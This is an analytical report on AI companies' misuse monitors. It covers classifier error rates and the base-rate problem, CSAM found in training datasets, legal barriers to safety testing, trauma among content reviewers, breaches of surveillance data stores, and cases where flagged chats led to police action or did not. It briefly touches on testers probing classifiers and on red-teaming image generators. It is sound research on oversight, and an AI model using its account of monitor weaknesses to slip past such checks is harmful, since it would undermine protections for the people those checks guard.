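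Companies' scanning did not stop when the EU exemption lapsed in April 2026. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would carry on. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but the number dipped only slightly, and the office could not link the dip to the lapse. Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. Companies did keep reporting without it, but because they also kept scanning, we cannot tell from the figures what would happen if they stopped.

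### What Anthropic's 0.05% measures

Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial on Claude's traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues ran the trial as a "shadow deployment", which normally means the system records its verdicts without acting on them.

The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so even if every flag was a mistake, it wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of harmless queries. To measure the actual false positive rate, someone would have to read the flagged queries and decide which were harmless.

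Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system, and their table of results gives 0.073% on production traffic for the previous generation. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, a nearly eightfold reduction that overstates the improvement over earlier versions. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system takes much less compute to run than any of these versions.

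The same table shows that a test can poorly predict how often a system refuses in use. The researchers had adjusted both the previous generation and the first intermediate design to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. On Claude's real traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were lower than in the test, and one was almost twice the other.

The average also doesn't show which users get more refusals. At 0.05%, someone who sends Claude ten queries a day would see about two flags a year. But the researchers found that the system's first stage, a probe that uses little compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biochemist should expect more flags than someone who rarely asks about science.

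### Why the percentages cannot be compared

These figures have different denominators, so the monitor with the lowest percentage isn't necessarily the best. Microsoft, for example, identified about 26,000 of the 9.6 billion items it processed worldwide in 2024 as CSAM, or 0.00027%. That percentage doesn't measure how often Microsoft was wrong.

| Operator | Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Who checked |
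|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | 0.00027% | Items identified as CSAM | All items processed worldwide | Not an error rate |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 0.05% | Flagged queries, right or wrong | All queries in the trial | No check included |
| Meta, 2024 | 0.12% | Decisions reversed on appeal | All items Meta acted on | Meta, if the user appealed |
| Google, 2024 | 0.54% | Flags that reviewers did not confirm | All automatic flags | Google's reviewers |
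| Yubo, 2024 | 13% | Flags that led to no action | All automatic flags | Yubo's moderators |
| German police, 2024 | 48% | Reports not criminally relevant | All reports from NCMEC | Police, under German law |

Meta's 0.12% and the German police's 48% can both be right. Meta counts pieces of content and rechecks them only when a user objects, while the police count reports and apply German criminal law to each. Errors are nearly always a tiny share of all content, because almost everything people send is harmless, but they can be a large share of flags or reports even when the monitor is accurate.

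### How rare dangers swamp an accurate monitor

Suppose an AI service handles one billion conversations a day, and one in a million is dangerous. Both numbers are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

The day then contains 1,000 dangerous conversations, and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also flags 0.05% of the remaining 999,999,000, which is about 500,000. So it raises roughly 501,000 flags, of which 950 are correct:

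precision = 950 ÷ (950 + 500,000) ≈ 0.19%

More generally, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags, then:

precision = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The monitor correctly clears 99.95% of harmless conversations, but more than 99.8% of its flags are wrong. Whether that matters depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only blocks one answer, half a million people a day have to rephrase a question or go without an answer. If each flag automatically led to a police report, the police would get more than 500 reports about innocent people for every report about a dangerous person.

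Matching known images largely avoids this problem because a comparison very rarely produces a false match. If Microsoft's tools had wrongly flagged 0.05% of the 9.6 billion items they processed in 2024, they would have raised 4.8 million false flags to find 26,000 abuse images. A text classifier has to infer meaning, so its error rate cannot come close to being as low as a good hash function's.

The usual remedy is a second check applied only to what the first one flagged. If it keeps 1% of the false flags and 95% of the true ones, about 5,000 false flags and 902 true ones remain, and precision rises to about 15%. But it also wrongly clears 48 of the 950 dangerous conversations the first one caught, so the two checks together miss about 98 a day, compared with 50 for the first alone.

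If people do the second check, they have to read all 501,000 flags. At five minutes each, which is also an assumption, that is a day's work for about 5,200 people. If a program does the second check, people need to read only the remaining 5,900 flags, which is a day's work for about 60 people.

The result depends heavily on how rare the danger is:

| Dangerous conversations (assumed) | Precision after one check | Precision after two checks | Innocent conversations left for each dangerous one |
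|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.19% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.019% | 1.8% | 55 |

In all three cases, about 5,000 innocent conversations a day are still flagged after both checks, but the number of dangerous conversations flagged with them differs. If people review everything still flagged, they read one or two innocent conversations for every two dangerous ones in the first case, but 55 for every dangerous one in the last. To bring precision back to 15% when one conversation in ten million is dangerous, the second check would have to let through only one false flag in a thousand. This is a problem for monitors that look for weapons of mass destruction, since those are the rarest misuses as well as the worst.

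### When a second check really helps

The 15% rests on the assumption that harmless conversations wrongly flagged by the first check are no more likely than other harmless conversations to be flagged by the second.

A 1% error rate is a lot to expect of the second check, because the conversations that the first check wrongly flags are not a random sample. They come from people like a nursing student asking about nerve agents or a novelist plotting a poisoning, and a second classifier may well find them suspicious for the same reasons. If it still flags 20% of them instead of 1%, 100,000 innocent conversations remain alongside the 902 dangerous ones, and precision is 0.9% instead of 15%. A company can find out which case it is in only by testing the second check on the first one's actual mistakes, because a low error rate on ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how it will perform on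 these.

Anthropic's system offers some evidence, but it is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's verdicts correlated less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' verdicts did with each other. This is plausible because the probe reads the model's internal activations, while the classifiers read the text. But they measured the correlation on attempts to get past the safeguards, not on innocent conversations. In those experiments they had also trained the probe on another classifier's verdicts, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

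In the trial on real traffic, the second stage flagged slightly under 1% of the exchanges that the probe passed on to it. That rate is close to the 1% in the example, but the second stage had easier cases to sort. The probe passed on one exchange in 18, including many plainly harmless ones that a larger classifier can clear easily. Both stages have already wrongly flagged the harmless queries among the final 0.05%, so the next check has harder cases to sort.

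A human reviewer can be more independent than a second classifier, mainly by using information that the first classifier lacked, such as the user's behaviour over time. A reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence and the label "weapons" has much less information and a reason to agree with the first classifier.

Human review catches errors only if the reviewer looks at the material. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, reports that the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The article illustrates the case with a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not checked the videos, and admitted the mistake only after netzpolitik.org asked.

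### What transparency reports leave out

The EU figures omit much of the information needed to judge a monitor. Meta counts errors by pieces of content, so its 1,800 reversals could have affected 1,800 people or far fewer. It also gives a single combined error rate for all its technologies, which could obscure a weak detector's errors. None of the five companies reported a complaint that had gone to court, but this may be more because suing is expensive than because the monitors are accurate.

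Governments keep worse records. The European Commission found that member states did not say how many reports were good enough to investigate, and only Denmark and Finland tried to separate repeated reports from new ones. For 2023, NCMEC counted 108,800 reports concerning Poland, while Poland listed 117. The Commission believes such gaps suggest that the states' data are incomplete. Without records of each report's outcome, nobody can calculate the precision of the whole chain from scanner to police.

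The number of reports is also a poor measure of the amount of abuse. NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell from 1.34 million in 2023 to 0.95 million in 2024. The organisation attributes a worldwide drop in 2024 partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Similarly, an AI company might announce fewer flags because it has fewer dangerous users, a better classifier or a higher threshold, and the total alone would not show which.

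The EU report's largest omission is that it gives no figures for false negatives. A company can estimate its precision by having people read a few thousand flags, but estimating what it missed is far harder. In the example of a billion conversations, the first check misses 50 dangerous ones among more than 999 million unflagged conversations. Reviewers picking unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 20 million to find one, which would invade the privacy of far more innocent people than running the monitor does. The practical alternative is to hire testers who try to get past the monitor, as Anthropic does, but real offenders may do something the testers did not think of.

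## Cases of unsafe training data, harmed reviewers and breached monitoring systems

Most of the evidence on contaminated datasets, harmed reviewers and breached data stores comes from case reports. These reports often show why something went wrong, but they don't show how common such failures are, because nobody counts the clean datasets or the unbreached stores.

### Abuse images in a dataset for training detectors

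NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, searched it for known abuse images, using matching software and then checking by eye. The charity's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images, about one in every thousand, that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The charity did not look for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

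The file-sharing site Academic Torrents had offered the collection since June 2019, and the images disappeared from the site after the charity sent a removal notice. By then more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection looked at 50 of these works and found that 13 used the images and 29 used the classifier or model. The 13 teams may well have had illegal images on their computers without knowing it. Teams that used only the classifier had a trained program but no images, which is much less dangerous.

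Mark Russo, who develops mobile apps, found out when he uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive and Google suspended his accounts for child abuse content. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he couldn't get back into his accounts for months. Google had identified the files correctly but misjudged Russo, so better matching would not have helped him.

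This case is very close to that of an AI misuse monitor, since AI companies and platforms use nudity detectors. It also involved carelessness. Whoever assembled NudeNet gathered pictures from the web in bulk, and checking them against an existing hash list would have caught many of the abuse images. The same thing has happened with image generators. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than a thousand abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset used to train generators such as Stable Diffusion.

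### Why researchers cannot simply check

Most researchers could not have run that check themselves, because the public may neither look at CSAM nor use the hash lists. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profit Thorn, set out who may do what, mainly under American law:

| | Public | AI companies | Reporting hotlines | Police |
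|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use hash lists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a detector on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM to test a model | No | No | No | Yes |

The police have the widest powers, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or expertise to use them. An AI company can sometimes train a detector on numerical summaries extracted from abuse images it has detected on its own platform. It must partner with a hotline or the police to work with the images themselves.

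Restrictions on who may store and review child sexual abuse material (CSAM) make detectors slower to build and harder to judge. Thorn's engineers told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that when a model performs badly, they have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to handle the material. No standard test set of CSAM exists, so outsiders can't compare one company's detector with another's. The Belgian cryptographers who found PhotoDNA's false matches had to use celebrity portraits for the same reason.

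The law also hinders testing of image generators. The usual test is to ask a model for forbidden pictures and see whether its safeguards block them, but generating child sexual abuse material would be a crime even in a test. Companies therefore test with harmless stand-ins or don't test at all. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, used pictures of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for nudity. They removed about 94% of the images of children from the training data, and the model could still produce a child in glasses. The result suggests that a generator can combine two things it has learned separately, though nobody outside the police can lawfully confirm that the same is true of nudity.

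To clean the data, they needed a program that finds children in photographs, and they warn that offenders could use the same methods to collect pictures for training an abusive model. They did not release the set of images they had labelled by hand.

The ban on testing matters more because clean training data doesn't guarantee a safe generator. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, which included violence, weapons, hate and sexual content. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the model's output was unsafe. When none were, 16.6% of the output was still unsafe. Nearly all of the test prompts were deliberate attempts to get unsafe pictures. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the output was unsafe, whatever the training data. Filtering helps, but a company that has filtered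 its data still needs to test the trained model.

### Britain's permission to test

The British government accepted this argument. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether a model could produce CSAM, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now allows ministers to create a legal defence for authorised testers, covering CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

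An authorised tester could mishandle what the tests produce. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) raises the risk that a tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, and keeps open the option of making such a breach a crime punishable by a fine. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it will help the Home Office design those conditions.

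Nobody can use the defence yet. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the section was in force but the scheme was not yet operating. The defence will also solve only part of the problem, because the Act allows people to test whether a technology can create forbidden material but does not mention collecting real abuse images to train a better detector.

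The United States has no equivalent. Federal law on synthetic images is also harder to apply, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a purely synthetic image is protected speech unless it is obscene or shows an actual, identifiable child. According to Mai and colleagues, obscenity depends on context and community standards, so one can't judge it from the image alone. A tester could hardly know in advance whether a model's output would be legal. Arkansas and some other states exempt testing from their own laws, but those exemptions don't protect testers from federal prosecution.

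Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption. Because offenders might pose as safety staff, she would protect only people the company employs or has under contract, Mithani reports. That seems a reasonable compromise. NudeNet is a good argument for strictly controlling who may hold such images, but that doesn't require banning all testing.

### A test that produces no images

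Part of the problem may be avoidable. Offenders often modify an ordinary image generator with an adaptor, a small add-on file that they train on a few pictures and can share separately. Operators of websites that host adaptors want to identify the ones trained on abuse images without running them.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, start from how these generators work. Most begin with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The researchers feed noise into the adapted model, record the activations in certain layers at each step, and never turn the result into a picture. They then average the recordings:

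signature = sum of activations over *m* noise inputs and *T* steps ÷ (*m* × *T*)

An adaptor changes how the model processes noise, so adaptors trained on similar material should have similar signatures. A simple classifier learns to label each signature as harmless, adult pornography or CSAM. The abusive adaptors stayed with organisations authorised to have them, so the researchers never held any.

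The method identified every abusive adaptor for three popular generators (18, 34 and 74 adaptors respectively). *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article by Zewe, describes this as "100 percent accuracy". That is too generous, because the method also classed some harmless adaptors as abusive, under 1% of them for the first two generators and 4.21% for the third. At the higher rate, a website that screened 100,000 harmless adaptors would wrongly flag about 4,200. Partly for security reasons, the researchers could use only four noise inputs for the third generator, compared with 512 for the others, and this may explain some of the errors.

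The perfect detection rate also comes from a small sample. A method that missed 15% of abusive adaptors would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against reading their results as near-perfect detection in real use. They tested one simple way of disguising an adaptor, which did not prevent detection, and left other disguises to later work. The method can't yet assess an unadapted generator, or two adaptors that are harmful only in combination.

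Still, this is progress on a problem that seemed impossible to solve legally. A second paper, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), also looks for abusive adaptors by examining their files. Testing without pictures also spares people from having to look at them.

### The people who read and label

Somebody usually does have to look, either to check a monitor's flags or to sort the examples that a detector learns from.

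The best-known case involved building an AI misuse monitor. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text for a filter that would detect toxic content in ChatGPT. From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama's workers in Kenya, many of them describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. The roughly three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

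All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. One described recurring visions after reading an account of sexual abuse. They said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and that the pressure to meet targets left little time for counselling. Sama disputed both points and put the number of passages at 70. We can't tell from four interviews how many of the three dozen workers were harmed, but the interviews do show that text can harm reviewers even without pictures.

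Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama had classified some of them as child sexual abuse in its own records. OpenAI said that it had never meant to collect such images, that there had been a misunderstanding and that it had not opened the files. As with NudeNet, people collecting examples of harmful content appear to have ended up with material they had no right to hold.

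A language model can now write the training examples for text monitors, as one did for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. That doesn't help the reviewers who handle flags once a monitor is running.

Better figures on reviewers come from social media. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Ruth Spence and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 213 content moderators. Over a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a quarter had low well-being. Moderators who more frequently saw distressing material reported more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to what happened to others. Supportive colleagues and hearing that the work mattered seemed to reduce the effect.

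A survey at a single point in time can't prove that the work caused the distress. Unhappy moderators may be more willing to answer, and those harmed most may have quit before the survey. But the link between exposure and symptoms is what one would expect if the material caused the distress, and it is hard to explain by who chose to answer.

A much more alarming figure comes from a lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, by former Facebook moderators in Nairobi who had also worked for Sama. A psychiatrist assessed 144 of the 185 people in the case and diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder, mostly severe, according to medical reports filed in December 2024. A clinical diagnosis is stronger evidence about an individual than a questionnaire, but these diagnoses are far weaker evidence about moderators in general, because people who sue over psychological harm are likely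 to be those who suffered it.

It is unclear how far this applies to an AI company's reviewers. They see conversations more often than videos, and nobody has published a comparable survey of them. They may also see fewer extreme cases if most flags are false, though a second automated check that filtered out false flags would increase the share of disturbing material they see.

### Break-ins at interception systems

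Telephone networks contain equipment that lets the police listen to a suspect's calls. *The Athens Affair* (2007), an article by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes how intruders used this equipment in Greece. From around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005, they secretly copied the calls of more than 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers.

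A software update had added an interception function to Vodafone's exchanges, but the company had not bought the companion program for managing and recording official wiretaps. The intruders installed software that switched the function on without leaving the usual traces. This software was discovered only because it interfered with some customers' text messages. Vodafone then removed it before investigators could use it to trace whoever was listening. The Greek communications privacy authority later fined the company €76 million.

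Twenty years later, a similar breach happened on a larger scale in the United States. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had got into telephone companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers had also accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of December the White House counted nine affected companies. It blamed poor basic security, and said that at one company, a single administrator's account had given access to more than 100,000 routers.

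A list of wiretaps is valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which can use it to check whether the police have noticed its spies. A list of accounts that an AI company suspects of weapons research would be similarly valuable. Otherwise, both telephone cases are only analogies, because interception equipment exists to copy live conversations to an outsider and an AI misuse monitor normally doesn't do this. The Greek case applies best to a feature that a company has installed but doesn't use, since nobody is likely to be watching it.

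Attackers can also get into a company's systems through its monitoring software. In March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into releases of Trivy, a free scanner that programmers use to search their software for security flaws. The code collected passwords and access keys from the systems where the scanner ran. Companies give a scanner wide access because it needs it to work, and the attackers gained that access too. A guard model that checks an AI agent's actions inside a company's systems may have similar access, but a classifier that returns only a score for a chat is much less useful to an attacker.

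### Stolen identity documents and exposed chats

Safety checks also create stores of sensitive data. Discord, a chat service, asked some users to photograph an identity document when they appealed a decision about their age. In October 2025 it announced that hackers had got into a system used by one of its customer support contractors. They may have had access to photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, along with names, email addresses and messages to the support team. The hackers wanted a ransom and claimed to have far more, which Discord denied. The contractor, 5CA, denied that anyone had hacked its own systems.

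Discord collected these documents to correct the mistakes of a system meant to protect children. An AI company that asks wrongly flagged users to prove who they are or which laboratory they work for creates the same kind of store of sensitive documents. Users should be able to appeal, but the evidence they submit can be more sensitive than the message that got them flagged.

Since May 2024, the law has required American companies to preserve for a year any CSAM they report. Mithani explains that investigators had been losing cases because companies deleted the material too soon. The longer period helps the police, but it also gives thieves more time to steal the material and careless employees more time to expose it.

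The closest case to a leak from an AI monitor's files involves ordinary chat logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database accessible on the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret access keys and users' chats in readable text. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. Wiz could not say whether anyone else had found it first.

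Those logs contained the same kind of text as a store of flagged chats would, and a password would have protected them. A store of flagged chats would be smaller, but a leak would be more harmful because it would link named accounts to suspicions of terrorism or child abuse, many of them mistaken.

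## Cases in which AI companies' monitors led to police

Companies sometimes deliberately give police a flagged chat because staff think the user may be about to hurt someone. Staff can fail to report a real threat or report someone who poses none. OpenAI did not report a user who later killed eight people, and Anthropic's reports have led police to visit or pursue people who say they were joking.

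### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a student commentary from a University of Minnesota law journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Canadian police cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

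The classifier had flagged the right person, and people had read what she wrote. If anything went wrong, it was the decision the company made next.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied in a letter that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its test for going to the police.

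OpenAI had already loosened this test by the time it wrote. Some months earlier, it had asked experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to help refine the criteria. The new version still requires a possible risk of imminent violence, but reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

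Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presents the looser criteria as a promise, but the letter describes them as already in use. The new commitments were to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, review the automated systems' thresholds periodically, and get better at spotting banned users who return. The last was overdue, because the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after being banned, and OpenAI found it only after her name became public. The police learned what OpenAI knew about her only after the shooting.

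A report to the police might have saved lives, but the attack came eight months after the ban, and the police would have received some violent scenarios without an evident plan. The assurance that OpenAI would report the account today is also easier to give after the attack. Reviewers who saw the same posts without knowing what followed might still disagree about them.

### The arrest in Florida

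Anthropic made the opposite choice fifteen months later. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, takes both messages from a local news outlet's account of the arrest report.

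The arrest report is also the source for what the monitor did. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, that these statements went to a human review team because of their severity, and that the team reported them. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case when *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it in October. The company has published the rules under which it may share data, but it has not confirmed the investigators' account of events in Florida. The reference to "key phrases" may well be a layman's guess, since the classifiers Anthropic has described in public are trained models that don't work from a word list.

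Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she said she uses AI like a diary. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. Press reports mention no verdict.

The Florida statute behind the charge covers only threats made in a manner that lets another person view them, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). A diary entry that nobody else can open would not seem to qualify, but a message to a chatbot might, because the company's staff can read what its monitor flags. If a court accepts that reasoning, the monitoring that detects the offence would also help meet one of the statute's requirements.

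### Threats against Anthropic

The Florida conversation was at least the third with Claude to reach the police since August, according to *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026). Most of the other known cases involve threats against Anthropic.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Anthropic has confirmed the case. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, "This is our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking. As of 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

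Anthropic told the police that a user intended to kill its employees and identified him, but it refused to show them his messages, citing an internal policy. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, objects in the American Prospect that the company reported someone for his words and then withheld the evidence. The objection is a good one, because although withholding a transcript normally protects a user's privacy, this user had already lost his anonymity, and the officers could not read the chat to judge whether he was joking.

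Police records show that the August report was one of at least nine that Anthropic made to the San Francisco police in 2026 over threats to its staff. Five came from chats with Claude or with customer support, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises the Standard's review of those records. In July a user said they would bring plastic explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, although its analyst told police he did not find it credible. The offices were closed that week, and no attack had occurred.

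In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote in an Anthropic support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a history of violence and judged the threat credible, but noted that the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man, who still uses Claude, later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do".

In the furthest-reaching case, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, was annoyed by Claude's answers and threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The company told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help, and the Korean police traced him through his IP address. On 2 December officers searched his apartment for explosives while a tactical unit reportedly stood by. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that they found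 nothing dangerous and closed the matter on the spot. The man said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. Police have not booked him, but they are considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot but never posted publicly can be a crime.

Anthropic has reason to take threats seriously. Days after the August messages, according to Brinsa, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But when the company is also the target, it has its own interest in the outcome, and an employee frightened for a colleague is not the ideal judge of whether a stranger is joking. Anthropic's security staff also keep a file on "persons of interest" and track their behaviour over time. Boguslaw, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that several people in the incidents Anthropic took to the police were already in it.

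### The father whom Google reported

None of Anthropic's cases is a clear false accusation, because the users wrote the threats or have not denied writing them. The best-documented false accusation involves Google. Kashmir Hill reported it in the New York Times in August 2022.

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where the company scans for both known and new abuse images. Two days later Google disabled his account. It also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, messages, photographs and location history.

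The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He could not tell Mark, because Google, which provided Mark's email and phone service, had cut off both. Mark found out from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. Hill found a father in Houston with nearly the same story.

Google did have human reviewers. The company told Hill that they had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, so a second look by people made no difference here. The reviewers could not see the conversation with a nurse that explained the pictures. The police corrected the mistake after looking through much of the man's private life, but even then the correction did not reach Google. An AI company that reports a user should at least have some way to learn what the police found, and to undo its own penalties if they found nothing.

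### Where to set the threshold

Tumbler Ridge is an argument for reporting users to the police readily. Failing to report a threat can lead to eight deaths, which is far worse than the frightening police visit that results from a mistaken report. Police can also check things that a reviewer at an AI company cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun.

But attackers are so rare that nearly all the extra people a looser test flags will be harmless, as the arithmetic on precision showed. OpenAI itself has warned of the danger of sending police to people who may have broken no law. Van Dort adds that arriving officers can startle someone, and the encounter can escalate into real harm. Sending police may be the wrong response to a mental health crisis, and people in crisis probably write a good share of the alarming messages.

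A looser test may also deter people from talking candidly. Someone with violent thoughts who hears about the Florida arrest may stop mentioning them to a chatbot, so neither the model nor a human reviewer can respond. Or they may switch to a model on their own computer, which nobody monitors. This seems likely to happen sometimes, but none of these cases shows how often.

Besides being too strict, the old test was flawed because a person who names a target, a means and a time is not necessarily more dangerous than one who doesn't. The San Francisco user with the plastic explosives named all three, but the analyst who made the report did not believe the threat. The Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote posts in which OpenAI found no imminent plan. Two cases prove very little, and the second is famous only because of how it ended. Still, angry people make specific threats they don't mean, and someone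 planning an attack has a reason to keep the details secret. OpenAI was right to stop depending on those details, though its reviewers now have less specific evidence to use and will have to rely more on judgement.

Strangers could exploit a company's readiness to call the police by "swatting" its users, which means making a false threat in another person's name so that armed officers turn up at their home. When OpenAI described its practice of referring cases of imminent harm to police, Futurism asked how it would protect users against this. A reviewer would be little help, because they would see a real threat but couldn't tell from the text who typed it. Before reporting, a company could check whether the login came from an unusual place or the account was opened the day before, which would catch clumsy attempts.

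The companies' incentives favour more reports. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI companies "face significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* also quotes his prediction that they will over-disclose, knowing that some of the people they name should never have been targets. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, claiming the company could have prevented the shooting. Florida had sued them in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Someone in Mark's position can also sue, but a company's lawyers are much less likely to worry about that.

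Outsiders cannot judge whether companies have struck the right balance, because companies publish so little about their decisions. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Read literally, that is much broader than either of OpenAI's tests, since the harm need not be imminent and may involve only property. Brinsa complains that the policies set out what Anthropic may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. They also don't explain what happens to conversations that reviewers read and choose not to report. Without knowing how many such conversations there are, we can't tell whether the five chat-based reports in San Francisco cover most of the alarming messages or a tiny fraction.

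### Searches a company chooses and searches the state requires

American law largely leaves these decisions to companies. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from giving the government their customers' communications, but it makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Van Dort points out that this exception allows companies to report but does not require them to. OpenAI did not break Canadian law by keeping quiet about Tumbler Ridge, and it would not have broken American law if the case had happened in the United States.

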